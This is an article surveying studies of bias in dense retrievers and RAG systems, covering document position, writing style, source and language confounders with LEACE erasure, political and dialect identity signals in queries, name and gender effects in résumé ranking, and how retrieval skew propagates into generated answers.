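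Across all ten models, the average PSI rose from 0.18 for the shortest documents to 0.41 for the longest. Cutting documents into short passages should therefore avoid much of the position sensitivity, but it separates each passage from its context. Most models favored early answers, but NV-Embed-v2 favored late ones. Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between position sensitivity and a model's size, attention type or pooling method, although within the Qwen3 family the larger models were less sensitive.

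In the same data, all ten newer models scored lower on the longest documents than on the shortest, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B dropping from 0.727 to 0.539. Standard benchmarks can miss this effect. KaLM-Embedding-12B had the highest score of the ten on a multilingual version of MTEB, but came second to last on the longest documents.

### Where the position preference comes from

Answers in MS MARCO tend to appear early in their documents, so a retriever could learn a preference for early text from its training data, but the preference could also come from the architecture. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) separated the two by training eight language models of different designs as retrievers. Each model was trained four times, with questions about the first third of Wikipedia articles, the middle third, the last third, or all three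 equally. Each training set had about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths.

After training, all eight models favored the part of a passage that their training questions had been about. On answers near the start of a passage, a Qwen3 model scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on endings. On answers closest to the end, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on endings. Some models had slightly favored the start or the end before this training, and a few kept traces of that preference.

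Training on all three parts equally reduced the PSI by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the lopsided versions, so the improvement over an ordinary retriever could be smaller. Balanced training didn't reduce accuracy much on tests that cover all positions. On one such test, it gave the best average for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the others.

Balanced training lowered accuracy on two standard benchmarks whose answers mostly come early. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 and the balanced ones 0.357. On HotpotQA, the averages were 0.338 and 0.284. The balanced models scored higher on SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out. A preference for early text therefore helps with Wikipedia and news articles, but it could make a retrieval system miss an exception on the last page of a contract. A developer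 who chooses a model by its FEVER score would also tend to choose one that favors early text.

Position bias can also be reduced without retraining the model. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) examined mGTE, which uses the vector of a special opening token as the embedding of the whole text. That token drew most heavily on the first 128 or so tokens of content. Forcing it to spread its attention evenly over blocks of the document made later parts easier to find. BM25 doesn't need this correction, because its formula counts words regardless of where they occur.

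### Writing style

Style is harder to test than position because rewriting a passage can change its facts as well as its tone. *Writing Style Matters* (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles, from formal and technical to casual with emojis. For each question from Google, ten retrieval models ranked the original passage and its nine rewrites. If style had no effect, all ten versions would have about the same average rank.

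The study measures departures from this with an unfairness score, which is the range of the ten average ranks multiplied by their standard deviation. A model that always ranked the versions in the same order would score about 26.

| Model | Unfairness score, original questions |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.10 |
| LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b | 1.35 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 3.30 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 5.75 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 9.25 |
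| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 11.29 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 16.14 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 19.29 |

Most of the embedding models ranked informal and emotive versions low and ranked the original or a version in clear, simple language high. Length may explain part of this, since the friendly and emotive rewrites were longer than the originals. It doesn't explain why the emoji version ranked low, since that version was about as long as the original.

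gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored highest, ranking the original Wikipedia passage first almost every time, however the question was worded. Developers often train embedding models on these same questions and passages, so the score may reflect earlier exposure to the text, which would make it weak evidence about style. Such exposure doesn't explain why SFR-Embedding-2_R and multilingual-e5-large-instruct both favored the clear and simple rewrites. They were the only models in the study whose training included text written by language models, and *Writing Style Matters* suggests this as the cause.

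Training again seems to matter more than the underlying language model. SFR-Embedding-2_R and LLM2Vec-Mistral-7b both start from Mistral-7B, but LLM2Vec-Mistral-7b had a much lower unfairness score. Most of the other models ranked documents higher when their style matched the question's, so an informal question tended to bring up the informal version. This could help users who want an answer in their own style, but it would disadvantage a tenant whose casual question is best answered by a formal statute.

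All these rankings compare versions of the same passage, so they don't measure how often an informal page with the right answer would rank below a formal page with a worse answer.

### Content and confounders in the dot product

A document's source combines many of these features, because texts from one publisher share a format, a typical length and a vocabulary. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political scientist who wants to group senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills by topic. Each group tends to contain mostly tweets or mostly bill summaries, because the two sources differ more than topics such as immigration and health care do.

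They describe the problem by writing an embedding x as a sum:

$$x = B_z z + B_c c + B_u u + \varepsilon$$

Here z is the content the searcher cares about, c is the confounders with known labels (such as source or language), u is the confounders nobody has recorded, and ε is noise. The matrices B_z, B_c and B_u turn each of these into a contribution to the vector. The dot product of two documents, numbered 0 and 1, then expands to

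$$x_0^\top x_1 = z_0^\top \Gamma_{zz} z_1 + c_0^\top \Gamma_{cc} c_1 + z_0^\top \Gamma_{zc} c_1 + c_0^\top \Gamma_{cz} z_1 + \dots$$

where Γ_jk is short for B_j^⊤B_k, and the dots stand for the terms that involve u and ε.

Only the Γ_zz term compares the two documents' content. The Γ_cc term adds to the score when the documents share a source or language. In the Γ_zc term, the content of document 0 raises or lowers the score of everything from a given source. For example, a text about legislation may score higher with all bills, whatever their subject. The Γ_cz term does the same with the two documents' roles swapped.

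An invented example shows how the Γ_cc term can change a ranking. A German summary of a court case has a content score of 0.60 with the Italian summary of the same case and 0.50 with a German summary of a different case. Sharing a language adds 0.15 to the score, and differing in language subtracts 0.15. The Italian summary therefore totals 0.45 and the other German summary 0.65, so the wrong case ranks above the right one even though its content score is lower.

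### Erasing a confounder with LEACE

Fan and colleagues remove the confounder with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is a form of concept erasure, which transforms embeddings so as to remove the information from which a chosen feature could be predicted. LEACE looks for the matrix P that changes the embeddings as little as possible while leaving no covariance between them and the confounder:

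$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\|Px - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Cov}(Px, c) = 0$$

The solution is

$$P = I - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{xc})(W\Sigma_{xc})^{+}W, \qquad W = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$$

where Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, Σ_xc is their covariance with the confounder's labels, and the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse for matrices that don't have one. Read from right to left, the formula whitens the embeddings, finds the directions in which they vary with the confounder, removes those directions and undoes the whitening. A constant then restores the overall average.

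After this step, every group, such as all German documents, has the same average embedding. No linear classifier can then predict a document's group better than always guessing the most common one, although a nonlinear classifier might. Fitting the transformation requires a group label for each document but no examples of which documents match, and applying it takes one matrix multiplication per embedding.

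The researchers tested source erasure on ten embedding models. The first test used newspaper articles, congressional bill summaries and executive orders that the Comparative Agendas Project had sorted into 21 policy topics. The researchers grouped the embeddings into 21 clusters and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. Erasing the source raised purity for all ten models. GIST-small rose from 0.380 to 0.549 on bills and news, and from 0.330 to 0.483 on all three sources. Some gains were negligible. For example, E5-small rose from 0.289 to 0.290 on orders and news.

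The second test used each document as a query to find its counterpart about the same court case in a pool of several thousand summaries. The US Supreme Court summaries came from Wikipedia, LexisNexis and Oyez, and the researchers erased the source. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court summaries were in German, French and Italian, and they erased the language. The table shows recall@1, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first, for the multilingual version of E5-large and for Nomic-v2.

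| Pair | E5-large, before | E5-large, after | Nomic-v2, before | Nomic-v2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.209 | 0.381 | 0.254 | 0.384 |
| LexisNexis and Oyez | 0.636 | 0.791 | 0.770 | 0.820 |
| Oyez and Wikipedia | 0.489 | 0.792 | 0.658 | 0.819 |
| German and Italian | 0.175 | 0.826 | 0.600 | 0.765 |
| German and French | 0.300 | 0.852 | 0.596 | 0.767 |
| French and Italian | 0.831 | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.979 |

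E5-large's rise from 0.18 to 0.83 on German and Italian is the largest gain in the study. Erasure added no information about which cases matched, so the model must already have encoded it, but the language term had outweighed it. Erasure helped most where a single direction explained much of the variation among the embeddings. In the German and French summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly.

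### When erasure removes content

The Swiss summaries suit this method unusually well because each decision has a summary in all three languages. The topics are therefore much the same in each language, and erasing the language removes little content. Fan and colleagues warn that the transformation can also distort the content part of an embedding, depending on how the content and the confounder are related.

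Suppose an archive holds equal numbers of German and Italian documents, and 80% of the German ones but only 20% of the Italian ones concern banking. Let one coordinate be 1 for banking and −1 for anything else, and another be 1 for German and −1 for Italian. The topic coordinate averages 0.6 in German and −0.6 in Italian. LEACE sets the language coordinate to zero and also subtracts each group's average from its topic coordinate. A German banking document ends up at 0.4 and an Italian one at 1.6. The dot product of two German banking documents is now 0.16, while that of a German and an Italian one is 0.64. A German banking document therefore scores higher with Italian banking documents than with other German ones, whereas before the correction it scored higher with the German ones.

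The researchers also checked for more general damage by fitting erasers on the bills and news or on the Supreme Court summaries, then applying them to other legal and news benchmarks. Average retrieval scores didn't fall. This suggests that removing one or two directions from embeddings with hundreds of dimensions does little general harm, but it doesn't test the case where the confounder and the wanted content are correlated in the collection being searched.

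The method also depends on good labels. When Fan and colleagues erased publisher information from the embeddings of English news articles, retrieval didn't improve. The articles came from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each. All the main tests also compare whole documents, while most people search with a short query. In 2024 another team, led by a researcher named Huang, used LEACE to remove language information in multilingual search and got mixed results. Fan and colleagues suggest that short queries may be less suited to erasure, but they don't test this.

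### Which models favor which languages

E5-large gained far more from erasing language than Nomic-v2 did, which suggests that language had more influence on E5-large's scores before the erasure. In *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025) measured this influence directly by recording the languages of the documents that five multilingual models retrieved. They used collections that pair queries in one language with documents in another. They spread the documents in one collection evenly over 14 languages, so a model with no language preference should retrieve roughly equal shares from each.

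Nomic came close to this. XLM-R, a general language model without retrieval training, mostly returned documents in the language of the query, and otherwise favored English and, surprisingly, Vietnamese. Multilingual-E5 found the right documents fairly often but favored the query's language almost as strongly as BM25, which can hardly match documents in other languages. A good average score in multilingual search therefore doesn't rule out a strong language preference.

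Contrastive training reduced the preference. Goworek and colleagues trained XLM-R on pairs of translated sentences, and separately on queries paired with relevant documents in other languages. Both kinds of training made the mix of languages it retrieved much more even and greatly improved its retrieval. On the evenly spread collection, its recall@100 rose from 1.6% to 68.0% with translated sentences and to 77.1% with queries and documents. Training on single words in context gave no useful improvement. Nomic had already had contrastive training, and more of it helped little. Its recall rose from 82.6% to 88.3% on one collection but fell from 88.6% to 84.4% on another.

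XLM-R was such a poor retriever at first that its original preferences matter little in practice, but the result is useful as evidence about what causes language preference. Ordinary contrastive training often draws each batch from a single source or language, which does little to teach the model to place matching texts in different languages close together. Training on pairs whose query and positive are in different languages teaches this directly.

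Language and position also interact within a document. Schuhmacher and colleagues joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one text, in every order, and compared the embedding of the whole with the embedding of each article. The combined embedding represented the first article best. But when the articles were in different languages, English articles were well represented in any position, and so were Chinese articles in mGTE. On a newspaper page with articles in several languages, a German article below the first would be harder to find than an English one in the same place.

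Rerankers can have language preferences too. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) used the embedding model BGE-M3 to retrieve 50 Wikipedia passages for each question from a collection in 13 languages, then used a reranker to choose the best five. Passages in English and in the language of the question dominated the choices. For one widely used reranker, the paper gives their combined share as around 60% in one place and over 70% in another.

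This could be reasonable if the best evidence were mostly in those two languages, and the questions do come from English-speaking Google users. To check, the researchers had a language model answer each question separately from the top passages in each language, then counted which languages gave the best answer. The best answers were spread across languages much more widely than the reranker's choices. But the method takes the best of up to 13 attempts and splits ties evenly, so lucky answers would make useful evidence look more widely spread than it is. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much the reranker missed.

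Wang and colleagues then retrained two rerankers with a method they call LAURA, which uses passages that had led language models to correct answers, whatever language the passages were in. Their fairness score, which is higher when relevant passages in different languages get similar ranks, rose from 0.594 to 0.663 for the BGE reranker, but only from 0.661 to 0.672 for a Qwen3 reranker. Both rerankers also ranked useful passages higher. Training the BGE reranker on a similar number of queries from a translated version of MS MARCO led to slightly worse answers than not retraining it, so adding more languages to the training data may not be enough if the labels still come from the same judgments.

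## How the wording of a query and the name on a document change the results

The wording of a query can contain identity signals, which are cues to who is asking. For example, two tenants may ask about the same deposit rule in different dialects, or two voters about the same minimum wage bill in the vocabulary of opposing parties. A retriever is sensitive to these signals if it returns different documents for two queries that express the same need and differ only in the signal.

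When the wording of a query changes the results, the retriever may return views the asker already holds, or it may return worse answers to some askers than to others. Accuracy scores won't reveal the first harm, because every document may be relevant and the asker may be satisfied, so a test has to look at the mix of documents. Comparing accuracy across groups of askers will reveal the second.

### Political queries and the lean of the results

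In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested five dense retrievers and BM25 for both harms. For the first, they used about 17,000 articles from AllSides, a website that groups coverage of the same story and rates it as left, center or right. They kept equal numbers of left and right articles in each group, so a shortage of either side couldn't explain a skew in the results.

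A language model then wrote 3,723 pairs of queries about 1,000 of these stories. Both queries in a pair concern the same story and the same angle on it, such as fairness or economics, but one is worded as a left-leaning reader might type it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. In one pair about a proposed minimum wage of $10.10, the left query is whether the raise would fairly reduce inequality and lift nearly a million people out of poverty, while the right query is whether it would unfairly eliminate about 500,000 jobs.

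The researchers also collected real questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives. Because people of any persuasion post in both, the researchers used two language models to estimate each writer's politics from the body of the post. They kept the 2,552 posts to which both models gave the same label, liberal or conservative, and used only the titles as queries.

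They measured the political lean of a query's results as

$$\text{lean}(q) = \frac{R - L}{k}$$

where R and L are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles in the top k. The gap is the average lean for right queries minus the average lean for left queries, so a positive gap means that askers tend to get articles from their own side. The table gives the gap in the top 10 for the paired queries and in the top 20 for the Reddit questions, before and after a control for vocabulary. An asterisk marks a controlled gap that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

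| Retriever | Paired queries | Paired, controlled | Reddit | Reddit, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.007* |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.015* |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.002* |

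The gaps for the paired queries are all significant but small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in a list of ten changes the list's lean by 0.2. A gap of 0.023 is therefore equivalent to one replaced article in about every nine pairs of queries, and a gap of 0.045 to one in about every four. In most pairs, the two readers would see the same or nearly the same balance of sources.

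These figures cover only pairs in which both queries found another article about the right story. Without this filter, the gaps were no smaller.

### Why BM25 leans too

BM25 is a useful comparison for dense retrievers, but it isn't neutral. Although it has no learned embedding, it had a larger gap on the paired queries than four of the five dense retrievers. Political camps use different words for the same things, and BM25 ranks documents higher when they repeat the words in the query. In *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology*, Guo, Hwa and colleagues (2020) asked experts for keywords that would find tweets about immigration and gun control. About three quarters of the keywords were significantly more common among one party's supporters, such as "undocumented immigrant" for one party and "illegal alien" for the other.

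BM25 appears to have no gap on the Reddit questions because it mostly returned irrelevant articles, which had no consistent lean. When Tang and colleagues counted only articles in the top 10 that two language models both judged relevant, BM25 had the largest gap, at 0.195, compared with 0.069 to 0.186 for the dense retrievers. These larger gaps are less certain because most queries had few or no relevant articles. BM25's figure comes from 512 queries and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.32.

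### Whether the gap is only vocabulary

Left and right queries use different words, so a retriever could produce these gaps without representing anything about politics beyond the words themselves. To check this, Tang and colleagues gave each word a score for how much more often one side used it, and added up the scores of the words in each query. For the paired queries they then fitted

$$\Delta = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{lex}_R - \text{lex}_L) + \varepsilon$$

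Here Δ is the difference in lean between the two queries, lex_R and lex_L are their vocabulary scores, and ε is the remaining error. The intercept α estimates the gap for a pair whose vocabulary scores are equal. This estimate stayed close to the original gap for most retrievers, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the gaps reflect identity signals beyond surface vocabulary.

BM25's result casts doubt on this conclusion. BM25 works only by matching words, so a control that fully removed the effect of vocabulary should have removed BM25's gap, but the gap only dropped from 0.043 to 0.038. Adding up a query's words into one number evidently misses much of their effect, and it may miss just as much for the dense retrievers.

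The control had a larger effect on the Reddit questions, where liberals and conservatives also ask about different subjects. With the control applied, the gaps for BGE-large and Qwen3 could be zero. For the other three dense retrievers, about half or more of the gap remained.

Tang and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to tell from a query's embedding which side it represented. On the paired queries, the probes reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 85%. In most layers of every model except BGE-large, they also did better than probes given only the vectors the model starts with for each token. So most of these models encode political lean beyond the level of individual words. A probe can't show whether the ranking uses this information, and Tang and colleagues describe the encoding only as a prerequisite for such an effect.

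Some of the gap may also reflect what the asker wants. The two minimum wage queries share a topic and an angle, but one is about poverty and the other is about lost jobs. An article about lost jobs answers the second query better, and right-leaning outlets may well publish more of those articles. As with the search for "arguments for rent control", a retriever that ignored the difference would work badly. A reader who wants the whole picture would still benefit from seeing articles on both poverty and lost jobs, but the experiment didn't test how the results affect readers' views.

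### Health questions in two dialects

There is much less justification for letting a patient's dialect affect the results. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, which often show up in its speakers' typing. Tang and colleagues compared health questions in AAL with questions in White Mainstream English (WME), using a corpus of 112,165 replies from doctors on an online service. They counted only the doctor's original reply to each question as relevant.

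The paired test used 4,999 WME questions and three program-generated AAL versions of each. The natural test used questions from real patients, 647 that a classifier had labeled as AAL and 659 labeled as WME. The researchers also had a language model translate the natural AAL questions into WME, then searched again. The first two columns of numbers show how far mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for AAL was below that for WME. The last column shows how much translation raised MRR for the natural AAL questions. Asterisks mark results indistinguishable from zero.

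| Retriever | Gap, paired questions | Gap, natural questions | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034* | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005* |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004* |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000* |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

A gap of 0.05 would result if the right reply dropped from first place to second for one question in ten. All six retrievers did worse on AAL in both tests, though BGE-large's gap on the natural questions could be due to chance.

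The paired gaps probably overstate the effect of dialect, because the program that rewrote the questions also garbled them. It turned "I have a problem with my gum" into "She have a problem with for me gum", which is not how AAL speakers write. Such errors would also help explain why the probes distinguished the two versions with an F1 of about 99%.

The natural questions avoid this problem, but they come from different patients with different complaints. Some of the words that most distinguished the AAL questions, such as "periods" and "baby", reflect the subject rather than the dialect. The AAL questions were also shorter, with a median of 309 characters against 358. The translation test helps separate dialect from these differences, because if dialect caused the gap, putting the same question into WME should close it. Translation raised the scores of BGE-large, Llama-Nemotron and BM25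 but made no difference to the other three, even though their gaps were between 0.062 and 0.077.

For those three, then, most of the natural gap may come from what the patients asked. Tang and colleagues estimate from this test that natural AAL lowers the strongest models' MRR by no more than about 0.015. The translator could have lost medical details, which would hide some of the benefit of translation. The patients got worse results whatever the cause, but training the model on more AAL text might barely narrow the gap.

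### Gender in ranked results

Identity can also affect results through the documents, and the earliest tests of this looked at gender. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, searched the MS MARCO passages with 1,765 questions that don't refer to any gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". They checked whether each retrieved passage contained words like "he" and "man" or words like "she" and "woman". In BM25's top five, the share of passages with male words was 3.0 percentage points higher than the share with female words. For a reranker built on BERT, the difference was 5.9 points.

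Part of this lean comes from the collection, because the measure doesn't subtract the imbalance already present in the passages. This doesn't affect the comparison between models, and the neural models leaned further towards male words than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons. But all the neural models reordered results that BM25 had already retrieved, so the study provides little evidence about dense retrievers. Rekabsaz and Schedl also chose their questions from those with the most lopsided results in either direction, so the size of the lean they measured doesn't represent ordinary searches.

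In a later paper, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) used documents that differed only in gender to trace where the difference in score arises inside five small dense retrievers. The difference was already present in the vectors for the gendered words at the model's input, and it then passed mostly through a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens) in the last layers. The same heads also help match the document's words to the query's, so suppressing them to remove the effect of gender could make the retriever worse at finding relevant documents.

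### Names on résumés

Tests of résumé search are better evidence than word counts of whether anyone loses an opportunity, because a recruiter may only see the candidates at the top of the list. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B (E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral). They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers and schoolteachers.

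The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé and left the rest unchanged. The last name was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. The first names came from a database of names that people associate with Black men, Black women, White men or White women, with 20 names per group in the main test. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity to it. They then tested whether the groups were equally represented among the selected résumés, running 27 tests per comparison, one for each combination of model and occupation.

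| Groups compared | First favored | Second favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

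These are percentages of tests. White names were favored in 85.1% of them, but this doesn't mean that 85.1% of the selected résumés had White names. With more than three million comparisons between résumés and job descriptions, even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant.

Black men's names fared worst, losing to White men's names in every test. Male names were preferred overall, but women's names won more tests than men's among White names, and far more among Black names. These results can both hold because each comparison takes the top 10% of a different pool. Still, the results within each race make the overall preference weak evidence that these models favor men.

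The race result depends on how common the names are. In the main test, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they chose White names that were about as common as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

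So the models may be responding largely to how familiar a name is, and not to race as such. Applicants with distinctively Black names would still do worse, since those names are rarer in text, but a correction aimed at racial associations might not remove the effect of rarity. The frequency matching is also rough, because the names include May, Hope, Jackson and Virginia, and counts of those in ordinary text probably include the month, the noun, the surname and the state.

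### Tests with newer and commercial models

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, with 100 names per group. All four models selected the groups unevenly for some jobs, but they favored different groups. Among the top 10% of résumés, White men were the largest group 72.7% of the time with Mistral's model, and White women 5.2%. With Cohere's model, White women were the largest group 48.1% of the time, and Black men 3.9%. These results support the finding that names affect selection, but not that White men do best across models.

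How often the selection counted as uneven also depended on how the researchers grouped the data. The selection was significantly uneven for 3.7% of job postings when they tested each posting separately, and for 30.7% of occupations when they pooled the postings for each occupation. They attribute this difference to the sensitivity of the metric, not to a real change in the selections.

When they also changed the name on a top-five résumé to one associated with another gender or race, the résumé dropped out of the top five 46% of the time on average. But changing the name to another from the same group had a similar effect. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top-five résumés. The résumés' scores were probably so close that almost any edit could reorder them.

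A high dropout rate is therefore poor evidence of discrimination, which would consistently disadvantage one group. Mistral's model tended to favor men's names. Changing a man's name to a woman's pushed 63% of résumés out of the top five, while the reverse change pushed out 28%. The other three models showed the opposite pattern and tended to favor women's names.

Gender can also show in the grammar of a profile. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) created masculine and feminine versions of the same freelancer profiles without changing any names. They used 11 embedding models to rank each version for 200 project descriptions. The choice of version often affected who made the top ten in French, Spanish and German, because job titles and adjectives change with gender in those languages.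 It never did in Dutch, or in English, where the versions often differ by only a few pronouns.

The models differed widely. With E5-base in French, when at least one version of a profile reached the top ten, both versions did only 20% of the time, and nearly all the shifts favored the masculine version. With the large Arctic Embed 2 model, both versions made the top ten in 74% of such cases, and neither gender had a consistent advantage. That model was also the most accurate of the 11 at finding suitable freelancers, so in this test, better search didn't require more bias.

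Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found less cause for concern in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, an audit of a matching system of the kind that their employer, the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, might use. They added details about sex, age, residence, language or disability to the résumés of 100 artificial candidates for five jobs. Changes in scores and in who stayed on the shortlist remained within the tolerances they had set. Two other measures gave borderline results, but one of these was for the unaltered résumés. The audit was small and didn't test names associated with race.

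### Deleting names, and what chat models do differently

Deleting names from résumés before embedding them would prevent the specific effect that Wilson and Caliskan measured, but not a preference based on other words. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested how much information about gender remains after such deletions, using a synthetic set of applicants, half men and half women. With the full biographies, a classifier identified an applicant's gender from the embeddings at least 96.9% of the time for each of nine embedding models. After they removed names, pronouns and titles, it was still right 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

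Training on past hiring decisions could create such a preference. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a model that matches résumés with jobs. Men wrote 72% of the résumés used to train it, and the paper reports that putting gender information back into those résumés widened the gender gap in the model's rankings by about 10%.

Results from studies in which a chat model judges résumés don't apply to embeddings. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that of 13 such models, only the old GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favored men, and it was also the only one to favor White candidates. Several others favored women. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that demographic cues had no significant effect on the scores or ranks given by GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. The cues changed the shortlist no more than rerunning the same model did. But when an employer uses a chat model as a reranker, the embedding model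 still determines which résumés the chat model receives.

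## How a skew in retrieval passes into a generated answer

People who use a RAG system mostly read the answer rather than the retrieved documents, so a skew in the top-k affects them mainly by changing the answer. Propagation is the share of a change in the retrieved documents that carries over to the answer. Suppose a new embedding model raises the share of retrieved editorials in favor of rent control from 40% to 60%, and the share of answers in favor rises from 45% to 55%. The answers shifted by 10 points and the documents by 20, so propagation is 0.5. A value of 0 means the change in the documents had no effect on the answers, and a value of 1 means the answers shifted by as much as the documents did.

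A lopsided answer can have three causes. The corpus may contain more documents on one side, the embedding model may cause the system to retrieve more documents from that side, and the generator may favor that side even without retrieved documents. Researchers separate these causes by changing one part and holding the other two fixed.

### A straight line from documents to answers

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, did this for gender and politics. They scored every part of the system on the same scale:

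$$b = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \big(b_1(x) - b_2(x)\big)$$

S is a set of documents or answers. For each text x, b₁ is 1 if the text relates to the first group and 0 if not, and b₂ is defined the same way for the second group. For gender, the first group is women and the second is men, so a score of −1 means every text is about men only, and 1 means every text is about women only. A text that mentions both or neither counts as 0. For politics, −1 is entirely liberal and 1 is entirely conservative.

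The embedder bias, E_b, is the score of the top-ranked document, averaged over all questions. It includes any skew in the corpus, because the embedding model can only choose from what is there. The generator bias, L_b, is the score of the answers when the generator sees no document, and the answer bias, R_b, is the score when it sees one. Kim and colleagues relate the three by

$$R_b = s \cdot E_b + L_b + \varepsilon$$

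where s is the sensitivity, which is propagation under another name, and ε is "noise" from other effects of the document, such as its quality or relevance.

The gender test has 145 questions whose answer could equally well be a man or a woman, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" The generator has to give one name. The political test has 200 questions, each with a choice between a liberal and a conservative statement. Neither kind of question has a single right answer, so a system can favor one gender or one political side without making a factual mistake.

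On their own, all six generators named more men than women, with scores from −0.51 to −0.67, and four of the six leaned strongly liberal. The embedding model, GTE-base, also leaned toward men (−0.25) and liberal views (−0.43).

To vary the embedder bias, the researchers trained GTE-base contrastively, either with documents about women as positives and documents about men as negatives, or with conservative views as positives and liberal views as negatives. They used ordinary training and nine methods that limited how far the model could move from its original state, and ran each of the ten with two learning rates and three training lengths. This gave 60 models for each question set, or 120 in all. From each 60, they chose 20 whose bias was spread evenly from one extreme to the other and connected each to all six generators.

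For every generator, answer bias rose roughly linearly with embedder bias. The same pattern held with a second embedding model, E5-base-v2, and with other corpora.

### One case worked through

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a gender bias of −0.52 when it answered without retrieval. When it used documents retrieved by the original GTE-base, an embedder with a bias of −0.25, its answers had a bias of −0.62. Its answers were balanced when the embedder had a bias of +0.38, in the opposite direction.

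If the original embedding model lies on the same line as the retrained ones, these figures are enough to estimate the sensitivity. Moving the embedder bias from −0.25 to 0.38, a change of 0.63, moved the answers from −0.62 to 0. So s is about 0.62 / 0.63, or 0.98, and nearly all of the change in the documents reached the answers. For the original system, the equation then reads

$$-0.62 \approx 0.98 \times (-0.25) + (-0.52) + 0.15$$

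The last number is the noise term, which is whatever is needed to make the two sides equal.

With an embedder bias of 0, the same line gives an answer bias of about −0.37. An unbiased embedding model would therefore have reduced the skew but left most of it in place, because it does not change the generator's own tendency to name men. This tendency probably shows most when the document leaves the choice open, either by naming nobody suitable or by naming both a man and a woman.

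Balancing the answers required an embedding model skewed in the opposite direction. A retriever would have a bias of 0.38 if 69% of the documents it retrieved were about women only and 31% were about men only. Anyone who clicked through to the sources would find them lopsided, even though the answers were balanced. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether people use the answers or the sources.

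### Why the balancing point moves

A developer can't take a reverse-skewed embedding model from one system and put it in another. Here are the political results for five of the generators:

| Generator | Alone | With the original embedding model | Embedder bias that balanced the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
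| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

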